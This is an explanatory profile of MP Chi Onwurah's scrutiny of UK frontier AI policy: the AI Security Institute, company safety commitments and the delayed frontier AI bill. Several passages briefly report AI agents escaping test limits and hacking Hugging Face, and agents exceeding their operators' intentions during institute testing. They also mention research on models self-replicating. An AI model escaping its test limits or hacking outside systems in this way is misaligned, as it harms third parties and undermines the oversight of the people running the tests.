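# Chi Onwurah on the UK AI Security Institute and frontier AI legislation

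## Chi Onwurah, her committee and how the UK oversees frontier AI

Dame Chi Onwurah is a British Labour politician and electrical engineer who has chaired the House of Commons select committee on science and technology since September 2024. In that role, she questions ministers about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK has no law specifically for these models. It has a government testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute), and some public promises from the companies. Labour promised a bill in 2024 but has not yet introduced it. Onwurah has spoken or written about all of these, though sometimes only to ask for a minister's view.

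### Career

Onwurah graduated in electrical engineering from Imperial College London in 1987. She then worked as an engineer for about two decades, on hardware, software and product strategy, in the UK, France, the United States, Nigeria and Denmark. Her last job before Parliament was head of telecoms technology at Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. An Act of Parliament lets Ofcom demand information from companies and fine those that refuse. The UK has no equivalent body for frontier AI. Onwurah has therefore worked within a statutory regulator of a fast-moving technology, though this doesn't establish her views on AI.

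She entered the Commons in 2010 as MP for Newcastle upon Tyne Central, and Labour almost immediately made her a frontbencher. As a shadow minister (an opposition spokesperson who tracks a particular minister), she covered, in order, innovation and science; the Cabinet Office, including cyber security; the digital economy; industrial strategy and science; and, from 2020, science and research. She had shadowed the science brief for 11 of Labour's 14 years in opposition, according to Times Higher Education's *Spurned ex-shadow minister takes science select committee role* (2024). When Labour won in July 2024, Keir Starmer passed her over for a post in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and gave it to Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser.

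MPs elected Onwurah chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 11 September 2024. The parties first agree which of them will hold each chair, and then the whole House votes by secret ballot. The prime minister therefore can't dismiss a chair from the governing party, and the chair doesn't have to defend government policy in public as a minister would.

### What a select committee can and cannot do

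A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines some part of government. According to a guide by the Hansard Society, a research charity that studies Parliament, the Commons has tried since 1979 to give every department its own committee, under a rule called Standing Order No. 152. Onwurah's committee has eleven members: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

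The committee's main power is to send for "persons, papers and records". In practice it invites ministers, officials, company executives and academics to give evidence in public, and almost all of them come. Ministers attend by convention, because a committee cannot order an MP or a peer to appear. Private witnesses are in theory easier to compel, but the Commons has few ways to punish a refusal and none that work against someone who stays abroad. Mark Zuckerberg turned down repeated invitations from another Commons committee in 2018 and faced no penalty beyond criticism. This limit matters for Onwurah's work on frontier AI because most of the developers are American.

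The committee can also write to ministers and publish the letters and replies. This is faster than an inquiry and often gets more information from a department. In August 2026, after the government announced that it would abolish DSIT, Onwurah wrote to ask ministers what would happen to science and technology policy (Markson, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026). Three cabinet ministers wrote to the committee about the changes on 8 September, and the committee published their letter online the next day (Science and Technology Committee, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026).

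Finally, the committee can hold an inquiry and publish a report with recommendations. The government is expected to reply to each one, normally within two months, but it can reject them. A committee cannot pass a law, amend a policy, or order a company to hand over a model, and its influence depends on how awkward it would be for the minister to refuse its recommendations.

### Assertions, questions and reports

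Onwurah makes assertions in her own name and asks ministers questions as chair of the committee, which also publishes reports that its members have agreed. Her questions may hint at a view but do not commit her to one. News stories tend to present all three kinds of statement as what "MPs" or "the committee" think.

On 4 September 2026 Onwurah sent Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). In July several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Onwurah asked whether the government believed that companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after that, or whether it was considering statutory requirements, but she did not say that the commitments were insufficient.

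In the same letter she also wrote about Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, the public agency that funds high-risk research, and had just accepted a senior role at the AI company Anthropic. She wrote that his plan to keep both positions "creates a clear conflict of interest". Two days later, Clifford decided to give up the ARIA chair. McDonald (2026), the science minister, answered her questions about him on 18 September and left those about AI safety for Narayan to answer separately.

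*Science diplomacy: Sovereignty, strategy, and the global race* is an example of a committee report. UK Parliament's *Select Committee Statement* (2026) lists it as the committee's third of the session, presented to the House in July. The chair normally proposes a draft, and members can amend it line by line and vote where they disagree. The chair votes only to break a tie. So a report can contain things Onwurah would not have written and leave out opinions she holds. The press releases that accompany reports include a "chair comment", which gives only her views even though it appears on the committee's own web page.

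### The AI Security Institute

In November 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and turned a temporary taskforce into the institute, a permanent body. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to the Commons, described it as the first of its kind in the world. He gave it three jobs: to understand scientifically what the most advanced systems can do and what risks they pose, to work with developers to strengthen models before release, and to give government independent evidence. It has never been a separate legal entity. The AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as a research organisation with more than 100 technical staff within DSIT, a department that no longer exists.

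Most of the institute's testing concerns national security and public safety. Its researchers give a model tasks in an area such as hacking and record how far it gets. Narayan cited results from May 2026 showing that the length of hacking task a frontier model can reliably finish had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models had beaten that pace. The institute has also compared closed models, which a company runs on its own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. On cyber tasks, the best open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute also studies how persuasive chatbots are and how to keep models under control.

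The institute's work also carries risks. Narayan told MPs that one of the summer's incidents, in which agents went beyond what their operators intended, happened during the institute's own testing, where staff had deliberately allowed internet access. The institute stopped the activity, investigated and published its findings.

Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, but testing a closed model before release requires the company's agreement. This early access is what the institute most needs from companies, because it leaves time to fix problems before the public has the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit this arrangement with uncovering dozens of vulnerabilities, but point out that the institute has no legal power to compel access and relies on the companies' goodwill.

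In September 2026 the institute's access to new models turned out to depend on the US government as well as the companies' goodwill. Citing *Politico*, Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House asked the two companies to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which the companies had launched on 22 September. A senior US official justified the request by saying that these were American companies and that Washington did this with every new frontier model. By Kelly's count, it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

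On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, a story carried by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Both reports relied on unnamed sources or on another newspaper, and neither company answered reporters' requests for comment, so it is hard to know exactly what the companies withheld. Nobody in this account broke British law, because no British law applied to what they did.

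### What companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

The promises behind this access come from several documents, which are vaguer about Britain than ministers' references to them might suggest. In June 2023, before the institute existed, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to their models for safety research, but no contract was published.

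At Bletchley that November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that they would cooperate on the risks. Companies did not sign because it was a statement between governments. On the second day, in a smaller session without China, a group of governments and developers backed a plan to work together on testing new models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. The developers included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The UK, as chair, published the plan as a summary of what participants had agreed. It set no deadlines and did not specify which models would be tested, how early, or what would happen if a test went badly.

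The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced more specific pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed first: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Others, including Nvidia, joined later. The signatories included firms from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China as well as the leading American companies.

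Each signatory promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before and during training and before deployment;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not;
- assign responsibility for all this inside the company, and put money and staff behind it;
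- publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and be open about how it was carrying the framework out.

The promise to stop is weaker than it sounds, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. Companies may also withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would create a risk if disclosed.

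The Seoul text is even weaker on outside testing. Companies are to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent testers or their home governments, which for OpenAI and Anthropic means the US government. Nothing in the Seoul commitments entitles a British institute to see an American model before release, so the September request did not obviously put either company in breach of them. The Bletchley agreement on joint testing is a better basis for a complaint, but it is also looser.

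Onwurah asked Narayan whether commitments like these are enough. In his written statement of 7 September, three days after her letter, he covered the summer's incidents at length but gave no view on whether the companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient.

### The committee after DSIT

Onwurah still chairs her committee, but it has a new name and a much smaller official remit. After Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the government announced that it would split DSIT's work between the Cabinet Office, the culture department and an enlarged business department, now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. When a department is abolished, the House has to amend its standing orders to change the corresponding committee.

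It was due to do so on 14 September, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). Under the plan, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee would become the Science and Technology Committee, with formal responsibility only for the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence and does not run AI policy or the institute. The old name was still on the notice for a hearing about DSIT's abolition on 15 September, and McDonald used it in his letter of 18 September. By 15 October the committee was officially using its new name, in *What should MPs put under the microscope?* (2026), which quotes Onwurah as chair. The House was still filling seats on the committee in November, when Steve Yemm replaced Allison Gardner.

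The department that took over much of DSIT's work answers to a different committee from Onwurah's, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, who is also Labour. On 13 October that committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then current representatives of four AI companies, then the institute and senior officials. The next day it announced a long-term inquiry in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published a first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. It found ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. These findings are evidence on questions Onwurah has raised, but she does not sit on the committee, and neither she nor her own committee agreed them.

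The narrower remit probably limits her less than it seems to. The Science and Technology Committee had the same remit before DSIT was created in 2023, and it still published a report on robotics and artificial intelligence in 2016, on the grounds that scientific evidence matters to every department. She can still write to the AI minister and invite him to give evidence, but Byrne's committee now has first claim on his time and on the department's replies.

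## Onwurah and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute

When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, the minister responsible wrote to Onwurah to explain why. She does not appear to have said publicly what she thought of the new name. She had already spoken about the institute and AI risk, and she objected when the government broke up the institute's parent department in 2026.

### Before the renaming

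Onwurah praised the institute under its old name, calling it "world-leading" in a Commons debate on 2 September 2024, nine days before MPs elected her chair. Her case for testing models before release was largely practical. She argued that testing would help AI spread by raising public confidence, because people won't accept it in public services unless they trust it. The speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which collects her contributions from Hansard, the official record of debates.

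She came back to the subject as chair on 20 November 2024, during questions to Peter Kyle, then the DSIT secretary of state. Kyle had already told MPs that the institute was at the forefront of AI safety and that the UK was working with experts from 30 countries on an international review of the science, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions*. Onwurah agreed with another Labour MP, Tony Vaughan, that frontier AI safety needed research, and she welcomed the government's commitment to protecting the public from future risks.

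Onwurah said that AI already affected everyone's life, and that her committee was launching an inquiry that day into how algorithms and AI spread harm online, as they had during the riots of summer 2024. She asked how the government was gathering evidence on those harms and their social impact "right now".

Kyle praised her choice of inquiry and then discussed the algorithmic transparency recording standard, a format in which public bodies disclose the algorithms they use. He promised that departments would publish their records, which he said the previous government had failed to make them do. Onwurah had asked about harm to people online, so his answer about the state's own software left her question largely unanswered.

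### Kyle's letter and his statement to Parliament

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The day before, he had told Axios (2025) that AI was a technology "to supercharge, not suppress", and that the institute would concentrate on AI's most serious risks. The timing invited suspicion because the UK and the United States had refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris earlier that week, and members of Congress were also trying to rename the American safety institute. In Munich, Kyle also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*.

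Kyle (2025) wrote to Onwurah on 24 February that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. His other reasons were that the change matched what the public expected of such a body and that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly been rising for 18 months.

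According to the letter, Kyle had set up a new criminal misuse team inside the institute to research crime and security problems with the Home Office. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He assigned those to other DSIT programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

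The institute would keep working with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and other parts of government. Kyle also kept one subject that people usually class as safety. He cited the warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

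On the same day, Kyle made a written statement to the Commons, and a minister repeated it in the Lords. The statement, published as *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), lists the same risks, mentions the same new team and has almost the same passage about Bengio's report. Kyle told Parliament more about the companies than he told Onwurah. He credited American firms with leading the way on security risks and called the institute's partnerships with developers a source of strength. He also said the institute would share its research with allies.

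The two texts also differ on whether anything was changing. Kyle told Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. He wrote to Onwurah that the institute "will not focus on" those issues, which reads more like a decision than a description of existing practice. The difference may only be loose drafting, but supporters and critics of the new name were arguing about whether the institute's priorities were changing.

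### What Onwurah said about the new name

Onwurah's committee published Kyle's letter online on 12 March 2025 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). Ministers usually tell the relevant chair about a change of this kind, and publishing the letter was routine, so neither indicates what Onwurah thought of its contents.

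She had an obvious opportunity to comment on 10 December 2025, when MPs debated AI safety (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). One MP complained that the government had narrowed the institute's remit to cyber-crime, biological threats and national security, leaving out algorithmic bias, discrimination and human rights. Onwurah intervened three times during the opening speech, but she spoke about regulation and the work of select committees, not the institute.

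Most of her committee's session with Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, on 8 July 2026 did not cover the subject either. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) records long exchanges on research funding, online safety, drug prices and mobile networks, none of them about the institute.

It's safer to treat Onwurah's position on the new name as unknown, because her earlier remarks weren't about it and could support either guess. She had asked about the present social effects of AI, which might suggest that she would regret the loss of work on bias. But she had also praised the institute for testing models before release, and Kyle was keeping that testing.

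### Whether the work changed

The government argued that the new name described what the institute was already doing. Kyle said in his announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. There is considerable truth in this. The government's November 2023 plans for the institute gave prominence to dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons and cyber attacks. But the plans also included tests for effects on society, including biased outputs, so Hogarth's claim was overstated, at least as a description of the institute's stated ambitions.

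Critics disliked the change for different reasons. Michael Birtwhistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, told UKAuthority that the government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* carried similar complaints. A year later, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), a briefing by Lord Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer who wants an AI law, listed the new name among the things damaging public trust.

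The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more worried about defence. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, pointed to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and intelligence uses of frontier AI. She argued that such systems are a security risk because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate this, but feared that it would do so superficially and help to clear unsafe systems for use. She wanted evaluation kept separate from partnerships with industry.

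Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, also objected, but from the opposite side. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she argued that the institute still focused too much on a narrow set of risks and should have become an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using the technology.

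The institute's later work suggests that it did not simply drop safety for security. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, it published RepliBench, which tests whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. That summer it launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping AI systems under human control. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) shows that Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the Lords in October 2025, included "risks from autonomous systems" in the institute's remit. By September 2026 these risks had become hard to treat as a side interest. The incidents that Narayan reported to MPs involved agents that had worked for hours or days with little human input and chosen their own methods, which is closer to the danger in Bengio's report than to crime or terrorism.

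Persuasion is a more awkward case for both sides. The AI Security Institute published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI changes people's political opinions. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, the researchers found that training and prompting a model to persuade made more difference than tailoring its arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A hostile state could use a persuasive model, so the study fits a security remit. It also provides the kind of evidence about AI's effects on public debate that Onwurah had asked Kyle for in 2024.

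The critics have a stronger case on bias, though. Kyle explicitly excluded it, and the programme he named instead is a funding competition with nothing comparable to the institute's early access to frontier models. Khlaaf's concern about independence also still stands, because the institute already depends on developers' goodwill and has since deepened its partnership with Google DeepMind. These ties don't show that its scrutiny is weak, and it has published findings that were unwelcome to companies and to itself. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge any work it does for defence agencies, because little of that is likely to be public.

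I think the new name made the change in what the institute studies seem larger than it was, but that the letter was accurate about what the institute would leave out.

### The break-up of DSIT

On 21 July 2026, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), Andy Burnham's new government announced that it would abolish DSIT. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services, as the government's fact sheet confirmed the next day. The Government Digital Service, which runs shared online services, and responsibility for online safety went to the culture department. Science policy and the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, went to the business department.

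This time Onwurah did respond, calling the ambition to spread science and technology across the economy "a good one" but warning that splitting DSIT's work three ways risked fragmenting it and overloading departments that might lack the capacity for it. She said the split would also take time and resources away from policy in fast-moving fields. Trendall (2026) reported these comments on 3 August in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*. They were Onwurah's own assertions, made as chair.

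A report agreed by her committee gave some support to her point about lost time. The committee found that the previous reorganisation, which moved the Government Digital Service into DSIT in July 2024, caused delays that helped hold up the government's digital plans. Members thought the Cabinet Office should have housed the digital centre all along, but judged it unrealistic to recommend another move so late in the parliament. Burnham's government then moved it to a department other than the Cabinet Office.

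Onwurah also wrote on 3 August to the three secretaries of state taking on DSIT's work: Jonathan Reynolds at business, Lisa Nandy at culture and Louise Haigh at the Cabinet Office. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office* (2026) lists the letter, which the committee published the following day. She asked whether the press had accurately listed where DSIT's teams were going, when the transfers would finish, and when ministers' portfolios would be settled. She also asked whether digital infrastructure and online safety would still have dedicated ministers. She wanted answers by 21 August.

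Neither Markson nor Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) mentions the institute in reporting the letter. Onwurah's question about teams would have covered the institute, but the government had already said where it was going. She came nearest to the institute's work in comments to the press, citing the "Hugging Face breakout", the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, as a case where "accountability is needed". She did not name the institute in her letter to Narayan on AI safety a month later either.

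Others made the connection for her. Before the government confirmed the break-up, the industry groups Startup Coalition and techUK warned that it would slow the institute's work, according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*. Hogarth told Raconteur that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, a serious risk for a body that relies on scarce technical staff. Raconteur also cited industry estimates that the upheaval could cause a six-month delay. The think tank Institute for Government had observed that DSIT struggled for influence at first and had early problems when it took on digital government.

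Ministers replied that technology should not have its own department. Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, told peers that the new arrangement would be "more coherent, agile and effective". This is plausible for the institute in particular, which now sits near the prime minister, beside a new AI Taskforce that drives the government's overall AI strategy. Narayan attends cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and the business department. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, would also advise the taskforce on security. In November the institute's directors published a letter to Burnham himself, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

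Onwurah's warning about overloaded departments therefore applies less obviously to the institute than to research funding or digital services, but her warning about fragmentation applies more directly. In November 2024 she could ask one secretary of state about both frontier AI research and online harm, because DSIT was responsible for both. Different departments now handle those subjects, though a persuasive chatbot could fall under either.

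## Her call for the delayed frontier AI bill

Onwurah came closest to calling for a frontier AI bill in March 2025, when she told the *Guardian* that she had thought one was coming soon but was no longer sure. Since then, she has usually raised the subject to report what ministers told her or to ask what they intended. By the end of November 2026, the government had still not introduced the bill, but it was seeking some powers over AI companies by other means.

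### What Labour promised

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the same sentence it promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and ministers have made much more progress on that second promise. In July 2026 Kendall told Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government had passed a range of new laws on deepfake intimate images (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

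Kyle said the frontier law would put the voluntary codes on a statutory footing and require the leading laboratories to release their safety data. Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, quoted him in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025) and took his words as support for giving the institute a statutory footing and regulatory powers. But Kyle was talking about the codes and the data. Parliament could make a code enforceable and have an existing regulator, such as Ofcom, enforce it.

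According to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025), one of the bill's main aims was to make companies keep their agreements to submit models for government testing before release. A company that breaks such an agreement today risks little more than bad publicity. A law would also have forced ministers to clarify the agreements' vague terms, because a court can't easily enforce a duty without knowing what it requires.

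### The missed dates

On 26 July 2024, three weeks after the election, Kyle said the government remained committed to AI legislation and would "shortly launch a consultation". In November he said he would bring in the law within the next year. In February 2025, anonymous Labour sources told the *Guardian* that ministers did not plan to publish the bill before the summer.

That summer Lord Vallance, by then the science minister, restated the commitment in the same words Kyle had used a year earlier. When Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, the consultation had still not begun. Olney had asked DSIT for a date and received a general statement about working with regulators. The year Kyle had given himself ended in November 2025 without a bill.

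### The *Guardian* interview

Onwurah gave her interview in March 2025, a month after the reports that the bill had been delayed. She said she had thought the bill was "coming soon" when Kyle made his promise in November, but was now worried about whether it was. She also argued that people need to see that they are protected, which is similar to the argument she had made in the Commons the previous September about public trust.

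In her most widely repeated remark, Onwurah said that her committee had raised the lack of a bill with Vallance and asked whether it was a response to the "significant criticism" of Europe's approach to AI by JD Vance, the US vice-president, and Elon Musk. Vance had attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" at the Paris summit in February. Onwurah did not answer the question herself, and Jackson does not report Vallance's reply.

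The claim that ministers were trying to please Donald Trump came from the *Guardian*'s anonymous sources the month before. Jackson conflates this claim with Onwurah's remarks, writing that she "warned" that the delay might reflect an effort to align with Washington. Onwurah plainly thought the possibility worth raising, but her quoted words don't make that claim.

A DSIT spokesperson told the *Guardian* that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward AI legislation". The spokesperson said it was still refining its proposals, which would encourage innovation and investment, and would consult the public "in due course". Eight months earlier, Kyle had said the consultation would come "shortly".

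Some circumstantial evidence supports the *Guardian*'s claim. The UK had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration, and it renamed the institute days later. But Keir Starmer had already put innovation ahead of safety in his AI Opportunities Action Plan in January, a month before Vance spoke, so ministers may have become less keen on the bill for domestic reasons too. Trump is also an incomplete explanation because the bill stayed unpublished under Kendall and then Burnham, even though Burnham's government sought powers over American AI companies in October 2026, while Trump was still president.

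### The *New Statesman* article and the joint letter

Onwurah's June 2025 article for the *New Statesman*, *Defining our optimal role in the global AI ecosystem*, mostly argues for using AI more and doesn't mention the bill or binding rules. She was "delighted" that the prime minister had committed the government's support to the action plan, and she wanted Britain to "go hard and fast" to catch up with its competitors. One of her examples was Sutton Council, which uses sensors to track elderly residents' routines so that help can arrive quickly if someone doesn't get up at the usual time. She wanted the UK to become a "trusted, innovative and ethical leader" in developing and governing AI, which a government could attempt with or without a new law.

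She also praised open-source AI, which she said she had long championed, because outsiders can scrutinise it and small companies can build on it. This complicates the case for a frontier bill, because no regulator can recall a model once a company has released it for anyone to download. In its November 2026 report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps it wanted the government to close. Onwurah could support both a frontier law and open models, but she would have to decide how the law should treat open models.

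Onwurah was still taking the bill up with ministers in June, so the article doesn't show that she had dropped it. On 10 June her committee published a letter to Kyle from Onwurah and two other chairs, Dame Meg Hillier of the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons select committees, and Dame Caroline Dinenage of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Joint letter from the Chairs of the Liaison Committee* (2025) gives its subject as a parliamentary working group on AI, and the file name refers to the "AI Bill". A joint letter is, however, weaker evidence of her own opinion than an interview.

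### Two sessions with Liz Kendall

Kendall first appeared before the committee as secretary of state in early December 2025. Onwurah described the session to MPs a week later, in a debate on AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, had just urged the government to introduce an AI bill. Onwurah replied that Kendall had assured the committee she would legislate against threats from AI "where there is a legislative need", but "did not commit to an AI Bill".

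Onwurah added that the committee was determined to hold Kendall to "that commitment", meaning the conditional promise, the only one Kendall had made. The promise would be hard to break because Kendall herself would decide whether a need existed. Onwurah did not endorse Mohamed's demand, though an intervention in someone else's speech leaves little room for a full argument.

Kendall returned on 8 July 2026 and took 105 questions in about two hours, none of them about the frontier AI bill. Members asked about deepfakes, copyright and Britain's dependence on American technology. Onwurah reminded Kendall of the committee's report from the previous summer, which had made recommendations on misinformation and AI-generated content.

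Emily Darlington, a Labour member of the committee, asked Kendall how legislation could keep up with technology, and Kendall called the process "unbelievably and probably unacceptably slow". The Online Safety Act had taken eight years and was still not fully in force, and AI chatbots had barely existed when the debate about it began. She was open to faster methods, provided they did not give ministers "Henry VIII powers", which let a government change Acts of Parliament with little scrutiny by MPs. Her complaint could be used to argue against a frontier bill, because a detailed law might be out of date before it took effect, or for starting on one soon, because Parliament would take so long to pass it.

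She was generally willing to impose binding rules on technology companies. She told the committee that social media platforms "had their chance to make it safe and they failed", and that the government would therefore ban them from serving children under 16.

Onwurah's sharpest exchange about voluntary agreements that day was over the 2G switch-off. Mobile networks are due to start switching off 2G in 2029, and some medical alarms and other life-critical devices depend on it. Emran Mian, DSIT's top official, said the government had agreed a charter with the companies three years ahead, unlike with the switch-off of the old landline network. Onwurah replied that there had been voluntary agreements three years ahead of the landline switch-off too. Citing a coroner's report, she said vulnerable people had died after the government left that change to the market without being clear about who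 was at risk. Mian conceded that the earlier agreements were "not crunchy enough".

The exchange shows that Onwurah will press officials on whether a voluntary agreement is detailed enough to protect people, and that its existence alone doesn't reassure her. She did not compare it with AI companies' promises, so it isn't her verdict on them. Telecoms companies also already answer to a regulator.

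Less than two weeks later the government announced DSIT's abolition, and peers soon asked what would happen to its AI strategy, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Onwurah meanwhile brought her own AI bill to Parliament, and her website carried a press release about it that summer, *A ground-breaking bill to protect people from AI stealth-twinning and personality capture*. The bill concerns the copying of individual people rather than the testing of frontier models, but it shows that she is willing to propose new AI law herself when she has a particular harm in mind.

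### A clause instead of a bill

By September 2026 the government was under more pressure to legislate. AI agents had broken out of tests, and the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were not acting responsibly. On 4 September Onwurah asked Narayan whether he was considering "additional statutory requirements", a phrase that covers much more than the promised bill. She also asked what rules required companies to report incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and whether he thought those rules were adequate.

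More than 70 MPs and peers wanted Burnham to go further and back Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government answered that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). In a letter to Liam Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) did not promise a bill but wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

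Narayan was blunter at the Labour conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, replied that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Narayan's argument also misses the main purpose of the promised bill, because the companies Labour meant to regulate mostly train their models abroad and people in Britain use those models anyway.

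Within weeks the government sought powers over those companies after all. In October it tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models. Ministers could impose sanctions on a company that refused.

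If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the powers would let the government treat the developer as a critical supplier and bring it within the law. According to Smith, this could cover most leading developers, because their models are so widely used. But the powers would depend on where a model is used, while Labour had promised to regulate companies because of what they were building. A developer could train a dangerous model and use it only internally without becoming a supplier.

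Smith opposes the clause because she thinks Britain depends on American and Chinese models and can't risk putting their makers off. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the European Union. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the UK had no frontier AI law, so something else must have caused its delays.

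Her complaint about scrutiny is stronger. The government added the clause at the last stage when Parliament could make substantial changes, and Smith expected 26 October to be the only real chance to debate it. Kendall had warned against this kind of shortcut in July, when she asked for faster lawmaking without less scrutiny by MPs.

Byrne's committee said on 14 October that it would assess the bill's new protections against the evidence it was hearing from companies and former employees. In its report five weeks later, it still counted the lack of statutory access to models and of a power to stop dangerous development as gaps. It isn't clear whether Onwurah has taken a position on the clause. The clause partly answers the question she put to Narayan in September, but she may not accept it as a substitute for the bill.

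### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

Burnham made his own statement on frontier AI to the Liaison Committee on 30 November. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) lists Onwurah as one of 15 MPs present. Byrne asked the opening questions about AI safety. Onwurah's attendance is not evidence of what she thought of the answers.

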